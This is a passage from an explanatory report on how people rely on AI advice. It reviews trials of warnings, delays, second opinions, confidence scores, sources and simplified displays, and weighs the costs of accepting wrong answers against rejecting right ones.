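One of Guo and colleagues' re-analyses found the opposite. In an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, online participants answered multiple-choice questions from a law school admission test with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Some also saw explanations, which raised their accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suspected that the explanations caused over-reliance. Guo and colleagues confirmed that people followed the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would, with or without explanations. But the reliance loss was very small, and nearly all of the shortfall was discrimination loss. A warning that only brought everyone to exactly the right level of reliance would therefore have barely improved their performance. Guo and colleagues suggest designing explanations that help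 people recognize where the AI is likely to fail.

How the loss divides depends on what the ideal decision-maker is assumed to know. In their main analysis, Guo and colleagues let this person learn from the recorded outcome of each case, which in effect gives them the answers. No real person could match that, so this benchmark overstates how much people could gain from better judgment. They repeated the analysis with a more modest benchmark that groups similar cases and reached the same conclusions.

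Both frameworks also show that an intervention can bring the amount of reliance closer to ideal while making its quality worse. In Guo and colleagues' re-analysis of an experiment on predicting whether defendants would be rearrested, participants who made their own prediction before seeing the AI's had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Schoeffer and colleagues found a similar tradeoff in an image classification experiment, where people who answered first followed the AI at a rate closer to the ideal but were less accurate.

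### The case for skepticism

Most experiments weight all mistakes equally, but accepting a wrong answer in practice can do severe harm. *Show me the evidence* (2026) names clinical decision support as a setting where too much deference to AI is especially dangerous. Any such harm that an experiment leaves out should be added to *a*. For the reviewer who starts at 0, the warning is worthwhile if *a* is above 13, which would mean that the original estimate of nine hours had missed more than four hours of further harm, such as losses to customers. But *r* may be incomplete too, because a doctor who rejects a correct diagnosis can harm the patient as badly as one who accepts a wrong diagnosis.

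People may also lose skills by accepting AI answers. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) lists concerns about professional deskilling, poorer learning, and declines in problem-solving and critical thinking. If people learn by doing the work themselves, they lose a little practice each time they accept an answer, whether or not it is right. This loss raises *a* and lowers *r* by the same amount. The warning makes the reviewer who starts at 0 accept 169 fewer answers, for a net loss of 48 hours. The warning would break even if the practice gained from redoing one answer were worth about 17 minutes of work.

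The argument that warnings preserve skills by making people do more work themselves is plausible for a trainee, but less so for an expert who has written hundreds of similar patches. It also depends on people doing the work by hand after they reject an answer, when they might just ask another AI. An employer who wants to preserve skills could pick the tasks that teach the most and have people do those unaided. With a warning, people would instead practice on whichever tasks happen to get doubtful-looking answers.

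Losing skill could eventually reduce the reviewer's sensitivity as well. If it fell from 1.5 to 1, the total cost at the midpoint would rise from 408 to 555. A warning would be worth its 48 hours, but only if it prevented this drop by keeping people in practice.

Errors that surface late affect both *a* and π. Blanchard and colleagues describe courts that have sanctioned lawyers for filing AI-generated documents with made-up citations. The courts held the lawyers responsible for failing to check the citations and did not excuse the errors as the tool's. A lawyer who finds a made-up case while drafting loses a few minutes, but one who learns of it from the judge can lose much more. An estimate of *a* based on errors that people catch early will therefore be too low.

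An undiscovered error counts as a success in the AI's record, so the estimate of π is too high. Suppose the AI seems to be right on 900 of 1,000 answers, but 50 of those 900 contain errors that no one has found. If these look exactly like right answers, the warning makes the reviewer who starts at 0 reject nine more of them, along with 12 more of the other wrong answers and 148 more right ones. The break-even cost ratio falls from 13 to about 7, so a warning that seemed harmful at a ratio of 9 is worthwhile. The more skeptical reviewer still accepts 30 of the 50 hidden errors.

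## What have trials of warnings, delays and distrust training found?

Several trials of measures against overreliance have recorded how often people reject right AI answers as well as wrong ones. In most of them, people became more reluctant to accept AI answers in general, and the share of correct decisions hardly changed. Results were better when people could easily check the answer, or when the measure varied with how much each person trusted the AI.

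### Disclaimers, highlighting and hidden answers

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025) tested three measures on 400 people recruited online. Each participant answered two difficult logic questions from the law school admission test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They answered each question alone, saw advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and then answered again. The researchers had prepared right and wrong advice for the law-school questions and showed both equally often.

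One group saw the plain advice. The others saw it with a single change:

- A disclaimer reminded them to verify the advice, since the AI might not know their full situation.
- Highlighting marked in red or pink the words to which the model had given a low probability.
- A hidden answer gave the reasoning without the conclusion, so participants had to work out which answer it supported.

The results for the law-school questions cover only cases where the participant's first answer differed from the advice. The sensitivities and criteria follow from the two percentages in each row.

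| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice resisted | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 44% | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 56% | 0.7 | −0.2 |
| Highlighting | 52% | 62% | 0.4 | +0.1 |
| Hidden answer | 58% | 63% | 0.5 | +0.1 |

Highlighting and hidden answers both made people significantly better at resisting wrong advice. People also followed less of the right advice, but those drops were not statistically significant. Each group had only about 170 disagreements, divided between right and wrong advice, so the trial could easily have missed a real drop of ten percentage points.

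The disclaimer is the only measure that seems to have improved both columns. Neither improvement was statistically significant alone, but the two combined were. People who saw the disclaimer followed right advice 1.62 times as often as wrong advice, compared with 1.17 times for people who saw the advice without it. If the disclaimer had no effect, a difference this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time. But Bo and colleagues made nine such comparisons on the law-school questions alone, so this is weak evidence that a generic one-sentence disclaimer improves people's judgment.

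None of the measures significantly changed how many law-school questions people got right. Participants answered 36% correctly on their own and 46% after seeing the AI's advice. They would have reached 62% if they had always chosen the right answer when either they or the AI had it.

### The same results with a better AI

The advice in this trial was wrong half the time. To see what the three measures would do with a better AI, let π be the share of disagreements in which the AI is right, and suppose both mistakes cost the same. Highlighting reduces the share of right advice that people follow by 0.14 and increases the share of wrong advice that they resist by 0.18. It therefore increases correct choices only when

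$$0.18\,(1-\pi) > 0.14\,\pi$$

which means that π must be below 56%. The same calculation gives 70% for the hidden answer. The disclaimer improved both percentages, so on these figures it helps whatever π is.

| | Correct choices if the AI is right in 50% of disagreements | If it is right in 90% | Better than plain advice when the AI is right in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 55% | 64% | – |
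| Disclaimer | 64% | 70% | any share of disagreements |
| Highlighting | 57% | 53% | less than 56% |
| Hidden answer | 61% | 59% | less than 70% |

If the AI were right in 90% of disagreements, highlighting would cut correct choices from 64% to 53%. Always adopting the AI's answer would be correct in 90% of these cases, so even people given plain advice were far too reluctant to accept it.

These are correct choices about whether to take the AI's advice, and the final answer could still be wrong. If a participant and the AI gave different wrong answers, Bo and colleagues counted the participant keeping their own answer as correct, since switching would not have helped.

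An intervention that makes people less accurate can still be worthwhile if accepting a wrong answer is much worse than rejecting a right one. When the AI is right in 90% of disagreements, highlighting makes people reject seven more right answers for each additional wrong answer they reject, so it breaks even when a false acceptance is seven times as bad as a false rejection. Hiding the answer breaks even at a ratio of 3.8. Both would therefore help the programmer from the earlier example, whose ratio is 9, if they had the same effect on patches as on logic questions and took no extra time. If the AI were right in 99% of disagreements, the break-even ratios would be 77 for highlighting and 42 for hiding the answer.

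The calculation assumes that people would behave the same way with a more accurate AI, but they may not. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI‑augmented decision‑making in face matching*, cite an experiment in which people relied more on a more accurate face-matching system even though nobody had told them how accurate it was. If people start out more willing to accept answers, they lose fewer right answers when made more cautious. The percentages at 90% illustrate how a base rate can affect a result and are not forecasts.

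The disclaimer's apparent advantage on the law-school questions did not carry over to the jar estimates, which is another reason for caution about it. People could move their estimates partway toward the advice, so the results depend on how far an estimate must move to count as following it. If only full adoption counts, the disclaimer raised resistance to bad advice from 68% to 79% but lowered adoption of good advice from 47% to 39%, though the second change was not significant. Taken at face value, the two changes together help only if the advice is better than the person's own estimate in less than 58% of disagreements.

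Hiding the AI's answer had a larger effect on the estimates, because participants had to finish the AI's calculation to see its number. If any movement toward the advice counts as following it, the share of good advice people followed fell from 91% to 67%, and the share of bad advice they resisted rose from 15% to 43%. Both changes were significant. Hiding the answer also nearly doubled the time people spent on the advice relative to their first estimate. Bo and colleagues suggest that some participants decided the advice wasn't worth the effort.

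People were poor judges of their own choices. In all four groups, their confidence in their law-school answers rose more after they had wrongly followed or rejected the advice than after they had chosen correctly. The disclaimer group did somewhat better when switching to the AI's answer, in that their confidence rose less if the answer was wrong. Highlighting made people rate the advice as less accurate and less helpful, but did not help them recognize when they had misjudged it.

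### Delaying the advice

Cognitive forcing functions are measures that interrupt quick, unreflective acceptance, such as making people answer before they see the advice or showing explanations only on request. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested several in 2021, using decisions about nutrition. According to Kokje and colleagues, the measures reduced overreliance compared with showing the AI's explanation straight away. But the 2021 paper reported the measures together, so it is hard to tell what each one did. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) gives cognitive forcing as an example of a measure that reduces overreliance but increases underreliance.

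Kokje and colleagues tried three ways of delaying AI advice in a face-matching task. Participants decided whether two photographs showed the same person, as a border officer does with a passport. The advice came from a real face-recognition model that was right for 92.5% of the pairs.

In the first experiment, 80 people saw the AI's advice automatically for half of the pairs and had to press a key to see it for the rest. They pressed the key only 27% of the time. They tended to follow the advice they asked for, whether it was right or wrong. When they didn't ask, they avoided some of the AI's mistakes but missed its right answers. Overall accuracy was about the same as with automatic advice.

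In the second, 77 people always saw the AI's verdict and could sometimes ask for its score for how similar the two faces were. People who asked for the score were less likely to follow the verdict than people who saw the same score automatically. They seem to have asked when they already doubted the AI, and the score didn't remove their doubt. Following the verdict less often hurt them when it was right, and helped them too little to be significant when it was wrong.

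The third experiment is the most useful here because it lets us count both kinds of mistake. For some pairs, 86 people saw the AI's advice along with the faces. For others, they answered first and saw the advice only if the AI disagreed.

| Mistakes per 1,000 pairs | Advice shown with the faces | Advice shown only after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, person's final answer wrong | 56 | 40 |
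| AI wrong, person's final answer wrong | 21 | 28 |
| Total | 77 | 68 |

The difference in the total was not significant, but people missed fewer of the AI's right answers and shared more of its wrong ones, the reverse of what a delay is supposed to achieve. In 19 of the 28 cases where both were wrong, the person had made the AI's mistake independently, so no advice appeared to prompt a second look. In the other nine, the person had been right and switched. On these figures, the delay is worthwhile only if a false acceptance is less than about 2.2 times as harmful as a false rejection.

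Kokje and colleagues conclude that delaying advice can reduce overreliance but increases underreliance. People did follow a smaller share of the advice they saw after answering, but they saw it only when they had reached the opposite conclusion, which makes anyone harder to persuade. Counting all 1,000 pairs avoids this problem.

The disagreements resemble those in the pooled data from Berger and colleagues. The AI was right in 64% of them. People switched to its answer 59% of the time when it was right and 16% of the time when it was wrong, which implies a sensitivity of 1.2 and a criterion of +0.4. If both kinds of mistake were equally bad, the best criterion would have been about −0.5. People were reasonably good at telling when the AI was right, but too reluctant to change their minds. They also felt more confident when they correctly rejected its advice than when they correctly accepted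 it.

### Adding a second opinion

Doctors and managers often ask someone else when they are unsure, so a second opinion seems like a good protection against bad AI advice. *Does More Advice Help?* tested this with 428 people, who judged whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative. An AI also judged each review and was right on 15. Some participants saw both the AI's verdict and that of a person who had judged the reviews without AI.

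People who saw a second opinion followed fewer of the AI's wrong verdicts but also fewer of its right ones, so their accuracy did not differ significantly from that of people who saw only the AI's advice. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 516 people, accuracy was significantly lower in two of the four groups that saw second opinions. The results were similar whether the researchers said the second opinion came from a person or from another AI.

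For a typical participant and review, the paper's statistical model implies that people with no second opinion followed 87% of the AI's right verdicts and 79% of its wrong ones. When the second opinion came from a person who usually agreed with the AI but disagreed on that review, participants followed 67% of right verdicts and 55% of wrong ones. Sensitivity is 0.3 in both cases, while the criterion moves from −1.0 to −0.3, so the disagreement acted almost entirely as a general warning.

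A useful second opinion should do more than that, but many of these were not very useful. The researchers varied how often the second person agreed with the AI, and in one group the two agreed only 30% of the time. With two possible verdicts and an AI that is right 75% of the time, someone who agrees with it that rarely can be right at most 55% of the time, which is only slightly better than guessing. Participants still became more skeptical of the AI when these people contradicted it.

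When the second person agreed with the AI, participants followed fewer of the AI's wrong verdicts, while how often they followed its right ones did not differ significantly. Perhaps any second verdict made them read the review more carefully. They did spend longer on each review when the second person often disagreed with the AI.

If people's accuracy stayed exactly the same, they made one new false rejection for each false acceptance they avoided. A second opinion that takes little time would then be worth having whenever false acceptances are the worse mistake. But the same changes in behavior would produce three new false rejections for each false acceptance avoided if the AI were right 90% of the time, and 33 if it were right 99% of the time.

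### Warnings about errors

Most chatbots carry a short notice saying that AI can make mistakes. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, compared such a notice with much fuller warnings about using chatbots for health questions. Of 500 American participants, 116 saw only the notice. The other 384 first read a series of cards, each describing a risk with an example of a bad answer. Some people's cards dealt specifically with health, and some also explained how the technology causes the risks, for example by generating text from probabilities. Everyone then looked at the same five health conversations with a chatbot.

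The cards lowered average trust from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale, and the health-specific cards lowered it more than the general ones. But people who had read the cards were no more confident about deciding when to use a chatbot. They averaged 3.85 out of 5, compared with 3.97 for those who saw only the notice, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Explaining how the technology causes the risks did not significantly change trust or confidence.

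After reading the cards, people were less inclined to prefer a chatbot to a search engine for medical questions and for advice on living with an impairment, but they still preferred it for emotional companionship. They may have sensibly judged which uses are risky. But Zhou and colleagues measured only attitudes, so we don't know whether readers would reject more wrong answers, more right ones, or both. People can also feel confident about when to rely on AI and be mistaken.

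*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports the best results for a simple warning. In its first experiment, 175 students played doctors diagnosing an invented disease from images of tissue samples. Each sample had dark and light cells, and the diagnosis depended on which color was more common. An AI labeled 60 samples and got ten wrong, mislabeling every sample in which 40% of the cells were dark and 60% were light.

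Before starting, one group read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another read that 80% were correct, and a third received no information about the AI's accuracy.

| What the students read | Mistakes when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|
| 20% of recommendations are wrong | 13% |
| 80% of recommendations are correct | 20% |
| Nothing about accuracy | 29% |

When the AI was right, all three groups made about the same small number of mistakes, so the warning seems to have prevented false acceptances without causing many false rejections. The gap between the uninformed students and those told "20% wrong" was significant only in the second half of the AI-assisted samples, after the uninformed students had begun to follow the AI more. The students told "80% correct" did not differ significantly from either group, so the evidence that "20% wrong" works better than "80% correct" is suggestive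 at most.

The uninformed students had a good idea of how often the AI was wrong. Asked afterwards, they guessed 22% of the time on average, closer to the true rate of 17% than the guesses of the two informed groups. Yet they still followed the AI when it made errors that they could have seen.

A second experiment, with 198 people, tested a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. With the warning, the share of the AI's errors that people repeated fell from about 30% to 17%. A third experiment repeated the test with 243 people and found almost no benefit while the AI was giving advice. People repeated 32% of its errors with the warning and 35% without it. Averaging the two experiments by the number of people gives 24% with the warning and 32% without it. The warning may therefore help, but by less than the second experiment alone suggests.

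In the third experiment, a group that worked without AI made mistakes on only 4% of the samples that the AI got wrong for the other participants. People could catch the AI's errors just by judging the colors in the picture for themselves. A warning that makes people look more carefully can raise their sensitivity in a task like this. It can do much less on a law-school question that most people get wrong even after thinking hard, because looking again doesn't show them whether they or the AI is right.

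The warning also helped after the AI was switched off. People who had used the AI without a warning had picked up its mistake, and still misclassified 24% of the samples of the kind it used to get wrong, compared with 6% for people who had never had its help. Among those who had read the warning, the figure was 15%, which was no longer significantly different from the unassisted group's.

### Intervening only when trust is very high or very low

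The calculations in the previous section show that the same push toward skepticism helps people who accept AI answers too readily and harms people who are already too reluctant. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, tried to push each person in the right direction. Laypeople answered science questions, and doctors diagnosed conditions from lists of symptoms. Participants in both groups gave their own answer, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and answered again. After each problem, they learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

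These trust ratings predicted what doctors did next. Doctors with high trust accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when it disagreed with them, compared with 8% when their trust was lower. Doctors with low trust rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise.

When a person's trust fell below 5, the system added an explanation supporting the AI's answer. When it rose above 8, the system gave reasons why the answer might be wrong. Both measures made decisions more accurate when they applied, by 8% to 20% depending on the task. Showing the same explanations all the time helped less, and constant supporting explanations lowered the doctors' accuracy. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people who kept seeing misleading explanations stopped trusting any of them.

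In another test, the assistant was a real language model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, rather than a simulated AI.

| | Same AI behavior throughout | Behavior adapted to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers rejected when trust was low | 65% | 44% |
| Wrong answers accepted when trust was high | 56% | 42% |
| Correct decisions when trust was low or high | 58% | 68% |

A plain delay also helped people with high trust. When they had to wait ten seconds after seeing the AI's answer, they accepted fewer wrong answers and made more correct decisions. For people with low trust, the delay instead came before the answer, with a message that the AI was thinking. This did not help, since it gave them no new reason to believe the AI.

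These are the most encouraging results of the trials described here, but each group had only 20 or 30 people. The method also depends on people reporting their trust after every problem. The researchers tried to infer trust from how the AI and the person had performed so far, but did poorly at identifying moments of high or low trust. Outside an experiment, people rarely learn the right answer straight after each decision.

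How much trust is too much also depends on how accurate the AI is. The simulated AIs were right 71% or 64% of the time, so a trust rating of 9 or 10 was probably too high. With an AI that is right 99% of the time, the same rating might be reasonable, and giving people reasons to doubt its answers could do more harm than good. Srinivasan and Thomason acknowledge this and suggest comparing a person's trust with the AI's reliability instead of using a fixed cutoff.

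### Error rates in trials and in use

The AIs in these trials were wrong much more often than many of the AIs that people use at work.

| Trial | Share of AI answers that were wrong |
|---|---|
| Bo and colleagues (law-school questions) | 50% |
| Srinivasan and Thomason (simulated AIs) | 29% or 36% |
| *Does More Advice Help?* | 25% |
| Vicente and Matute | 17% |
| Kokje and colleagues | 7.5% |

The AI models that Ahuja tested on six kinds of financial document work were wrong 0% to 20% of the time, depending on the task.

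*Does More Advice Help?* deliberately avoided training a very accurate model, so that there would be enough wrong verdicts to study. Kokje and colleagues kept their model's true accuracy, which reduced statistical power because each person saw only three wrong verdicts in every 40 pairs. In the third experiment, this left 258 decisions per condition about wrong AI answers, compared with 3,182 about right ones. Trials with realistically low error rates therefore need to be larger to show that a warning prevents false acceptances.

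The gap is smaller than the table suggests for people who form their own answer first, because the AI's answer matters only when it differs from theirs. The face-recognition model was right 92.5% of the time overall but only 64% of the time when it disagreed with people, because people got most of the easy pairs right too. At 64% accuracy, and with the effects that Bo and colleagues measured, highlighting would lower correct choices from 58% to 56%, while the hidden answer would raise them to 60%.

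As the AI improves, though, the person is more often the one who is wrong when the two disagree. The participants' first answers were right about 88% of the time. If the AI were right 99% of the time and its errors were unrelated to theirs, it would be right in about 93% of disagreements. Highlighting would then cut correct choices in those cases from 64% to 53%, and the hidden answer would cut them to 58%. For someone who judges the AI's answers without first forming their own, the chance that an answer is right is the AI's overall accuracy.

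An organization can redo these calculations with its own error rate. It should also test the measure on a sample of its own work, because a trial with a 50% error rate cannot show how people respond to a warning about errors they almost never see.

### The same problem with news

Misinformation researchers have seen this problem on a larger scale. The experiments by Hoes and colleagues, mentioned in the previous section, covered 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Participants saw two posts on an imitation Facebook page. Depending on the group, the posts contained fact-checks, tips for judging the news, or news stories about misinformation. A control group saw none of these. Everyone then rated the accuracy of three true claims and two false ones on a four-point scale.

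In the United States, five of the six versions reduced belief in false claims, but four of the six also reduced belief in true ones. The last column applies the calculation used for the law-school questions. In this calculation, a point of lost belief in a true claim counts as much against a version as a point of belief in a false one.

| What American participants saw | Fall in belief in false claims | Fall in belief in true claims | Helps if the share of true claims is below |
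|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checks that emphasize who made the claim | 0.35 | 0.11 | 77% |
| News about misinformation, with context on how rare it is | 0.27 | 0.13 | 67% |
| News about misinformation, without that context | 0.14 | 0.13 | 53% |

Tips on spotting biased reporting did worse than any of these, because they reduced belief in true claims without significantly reducing belief in false ones. The results in Poland were similar. In Hong Kong, none of the effects was significant, perhaps because the sample was younger.

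If 95% of the claims people come across are true, the fact-checks in the table are worthwhile only if believing a false claim is more than about six times as bad as doubting a true one. For news about misinformation without context, it would have to be more than about 17 times as bad.

In the United States, both kinds of fact-check made people more skeptical and also widened the gap between how accurate they thought the true and false claims were. The tips and the news stories did not widen this gap, and in Poland the stories without context narrowed it. Unlike general tips, a fact-check gives people evidence about a particular claim. But the false claims in the final test were new to participants, so the fact-checks must have had some effect beyond the claims they corrected.

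When the researchers questioned the American participants again a week later, both the benefits and the harms had disappeared. An organization that wanted a lasting effect would have to repeat its warnings, but Bo and colleagues point out that people learn to ignore a warning they see all the time. They suggest showing disclaimers only where errors are especially likely.

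## What helps people tell right answers from wrong ones?

Most of the warnings and delays in the previous section made people more reluctant to accept answers, so they accepted fewer wrong answers but rejected more right ones. Higher sensitivity can reduce both kinds of mistake. It moves the curves for right and wrong answers apart, so a threshold midway between them is farther from the center of each.

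For the reviewer with 1,000 answers, at *a* = 9 and *r* = 1, raising *d′* from 1.5 to 2 with the criterion at 0 cuts the time lost to mistakes from 408 hours to 286. The improvement saves 122 hours, so it is worth up to seven minutes of extra work per answer. If the criterion stays at 0, both kinds of mistake become rarer whatever the base rate and the ratio of *a* to *r*. An organization therefore needs *a* and *r* only to decide how much time the improvement is worth.

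In Shaw and Nave's puzzles, paying people and also giving them feedback seemed to raise their sensitivity, meaning their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Highlighting uncertain words did little to improve sensitivity. Using an independent tie-breaker means nobody has to judge the advice. Other methods give people better evidence about each answer or change which answers they have to judge.

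### Confidence that ranks answers correctly

An AI's stated confidence can be well calibrated and still useless for telling right answers from wrong ones, like the weak check that scored every answer at 90%. If an AI instead reported 60% for every right answer and 50% for every wrong one, it would be badly calibrated, but anyone who learned the pattern could sort the answers perfectly.

Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, call this ability to rank right answers above wrong ones metacognitive sensitivity. They measure it by the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. In their model, the scores (suitably rescaled) form two bell curves a distance *d* apart, and

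$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

So *d* measures how well the AI's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, as *d′* does for a reviewer's judgment. Developers can often fix calibration afterwards by relabeling the scores, but this doesn't change their order, so better ranking usually requires changing the model. Calibration still matters to someone who compares the displayed number with *p\**.

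To test the effect of ranking, Li and Steyvers had 110 people watch moving dots and pick the most common of four colors. Participants answered, saw a simulated AI's answer and confidence, and could then change their answer. Each person worked with one of five AIs. The last column shows what the model's formula gives for an ideal decision-maker whose confidence in their own answers is always 55%, which was the participants' average accuracy.

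| AI's accuracy | AI's AUC | People alone | People with the AI | Ideal decision-maker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% | 66% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% | 71% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% | 76% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% | 82% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% | 77% |

With the AI's accuracy fixed at 66%, better ranking raised people's final accuracy from 67% to 78%. The AI that was right only 55% of the time helped people more than three of the more accurate AIs did, because people could tell when to ignore it. A less accurate AI can't help more when a person has no useful judgment of their own, because they should then follow the AI every time and only its accuracy matters.

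In Bartlett and McCarley's experiments, people who saw scores for how strong the decision aid's evidence was did no better than people who saw only its answer. Participants had a good chance to find out what the scores meant because they learned the right answer after each of 100 trials, feedback that most users of AI don't get.

Real confidence scores also rank answers less well than the best simulated ones. *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026) used the probabilities that language models gave to the words in their answers and found AUCs from 0.73 to 0.86. These correspond to a *d* of about 0.9 to 1.5 by the formula above. If this evidence were unrelated to the reviewer's own and the reviewer weighed both perfectly, *d′* would rise from 1.5 to between 1.7 and 2.1, and the total cost would fall from 408 to between 350 and 260. Real reviewers would probably gain less.

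### Sources and explanations

How much a confidence score helps depends on how well the AI estimates its own accuracy. A source or an explanation might let people check the answer directly, but many explanations don't. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it helps a person verify the answer.

In their maze example, an AI reports that there is a way through, and a person must decide whether to believe it. Without an explanation, they have to solve the maze themselves or trust the AI. If the AI highlights a path, they can trace it in seconds. A highlighted path that runs into a wall proves that the explanation is wrong, but not that the answer is wrong, because another path may exist. In the checking rule, a good explanation lowers *k*, the cost of a check.

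Most explanations in this research instead show which features influenced the AI, such as the words that made it classify a review as fake. A person can find those words reasonable and still not know whether the review is fake. Fok and Weld list 29 tests of explanations from earlier papers. In five, the explanation made the answer verifiable, and in all five, people with the AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. The same happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three, the AI's answer and confidence score had the same effect without an explanation. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided themselves which explanations made answers verifiable, and the studies' results were already known when they did.

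In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 people eight difficult factual questions each, such as whether lungs or skin contain a higher percentage of water. An AI assistant answered every question and was right half the time. Some answers came with an explanation, some with three links to sources, some with both and some with neither. The last two columns of the table follow from the acceptance rates.

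| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% | −0.3 | −0.6 |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% | −0.2 | −0.9 |
| Sources | 73% | 68% | 0.2 | −0.5 |
| Both | 80% | 77% | 0.1 | −0.8 |

Sensitivity is negative in the first two rows because people found the wrong answers more believable than the right ones. The researchers had chosen questions that fewer than half of a pilot group got right. Sources raised sensitivity by about 0.5 and barely changed the criterion. Explanations mainly made people more willing to accept the AI's answers, whether right or wrong.

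That readiness helps when the AI is usually right. If people behaved the same way with an AI that was right 90% of the time, they would get 74% of the questions right with sources and an explanation, and 69% with sources alone. Leaving out the explanation would be better only if a false acceptance were more than 6.7 times as bad as a false rejection.

The benefit of sources depends on people opening them, and 189 of the 308 participants never did. When people opened at least one, they accepted 82% of right answers and 63% of wrong ones, a sensitivity of 0.6. When they had sources but opened none, they accepted about 75% of both and showed no sensitivity. Opening sources may not explain the whole difference, since careful people are probably more likely to open them. People also spent longer on a question when they opened a source (2.1 minutes) than when they didn't (1.1 minutes).

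Even the people who looked at the sources accepted most of the wrong answers. The links were also better than many that AI systems produce, because all were real and relevant and tended to be accurate. Kim and colleagues warn that fake or irrelevant sources could make a wrong answer look more trustworthy, particularly since some participants treated links alone as a good sign.

Contradictions gave people another cue. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted 70% of the answers with contradictory explanations and 83% of those with consistent ones. The researchers hadn't planted the contradictions, so the three questions may have differed in other ways. The researchers suggest using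 software to highlight contradictions, which would show people a specific reason for doubt.

### How much of the AI's estimate to show

When an AI can estimate the probability that it is right, a designer can show people that number, simplify it, or have the AI decide the clear cases alone. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky worked out how to choose among these options in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised January 2026). In their experiment, people judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. They had calibrated probabilities from OpenAI's GPT-4o to help them and could also search the web.

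The method depends on one measured curve, *V*(*x*), the chance that a person judges a statement correctly when the AI gives it a probability *x* of being true. If the curve bends upward, replacing one vague signal with two more precise ones raises average accuracy, so it is best to show the exact probability. If people stopped making an effort whenever the AI looked confident, the curve could bend downward, and hiding some detail would improve accuracy.

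The curve estimated from 1,501 people bent upward, even though they spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI gave it a 100% probability of being true than when it gave 50%. At 50%, where the AI's probability was uninformative, people were right 62% of the time. But when the probability was below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better by copying the AI's answer.

A second stage tested five designs with 2,000 people. In the last two, the AI decided the cases where it was confident, and the average times cover all statements, including those nobody had to read.

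| Design | Correct decisions | Time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People decide without the AI's probability | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People see one of three probability levels | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
| People see the exact probability | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest without its probability | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| AI decides confident cases, people see its probability for the rest | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

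The AI alone would have been right 73.3% of the time. People improved on that when they judged only the cases where the AI was unsure, and showing them its probability for those cases added almost nothing. A statistical model that optimally combined the AI's probabilities with people's own judgments reached 75.3%, so a better display could have added little.

People underused the AI mainly because they overrated their own knowledge. When they reported that a statement was definitely false, it was true 29% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that people gave the AI's probability about the right weight but gave their own evidence too much. Telling such people that the AI is reliable may do little, since they don't especially doubt it.

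These results weight both mistakes equally. If one mistake is worse than the other, the designer would have to measure expected loss instead of accuracy at each probability, and the cutoffs of 33% and 69% would change.

In *Calibrated Coarsening* (Dreyfuss and Hoong, 2025), showing people less information from an AI helped them make correct decisions. In the study, 150 loan specialists approved or refused simplified versions of real applications. Some saw an AI's score for the application, and others saw only whether the score was above a cutoff. With the cutoff at 50%, specialists made 4 percentage points more correct decisions than with the full score and 6 points more than without AI. They also decided about 7% faster than with the full score.

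Showing less detail about the AI's score can keep people from overreacting to their own impressions in borderline cases. Suppose the AI gives a loan applicant a 55% chance of repaying, but the specialist has a bad feeling and refuses. If the screen showed only that the score was above 50%, this applicant would look the same as one with a score of 90%, and the specialist would be more likely to approve the loan.

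The best cutoff is roughly *p\**, the point where someone relying on the AI alone would change their decision. The specialists earned the same bonus for every correct decision, so *p\** was 50%. Cutoffs of 30% and 70% gave worse results. For the programmer, the display should show whether a patch is at least 90% likely to be right.

In Dreyfuss and Hoong's study, the specialists' judgment did not help predict repayment once the AI's score was known, so letting the AI decide would have been more accurate still. The fact-checkers could look things up, and a three-level display helped them no more than the exact probability did. Simplifying the signal therefore seems most useful where people add little information but must make the final decision, for example because the law requires it.

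### Advice only when it is likely to help

An AI can also withhold advice that a person is likely to ignore or misuse. Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024), in *The Value of AI Advice*, designed an advisor that does this for people who have already made their own decision. Dealing with advice that contradicts that decision takes time and effort, worth α. The advisor estimates how likely the person is to accept the advice, based on how confident the person and the AI are. It gives the advice only if doing so lowers the expected loss.

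For a yes-or-no decision, their loss formula leads to a simple rule. Let *q* be the chance that the AI is right in this disagreement and *w* the chance that the person will follow it. Advising gains *r* if the AI is right and loses *a* if it is wrong, but only when the person follows the advice, while the effort α is spent either way. The AI should therefore advise only when

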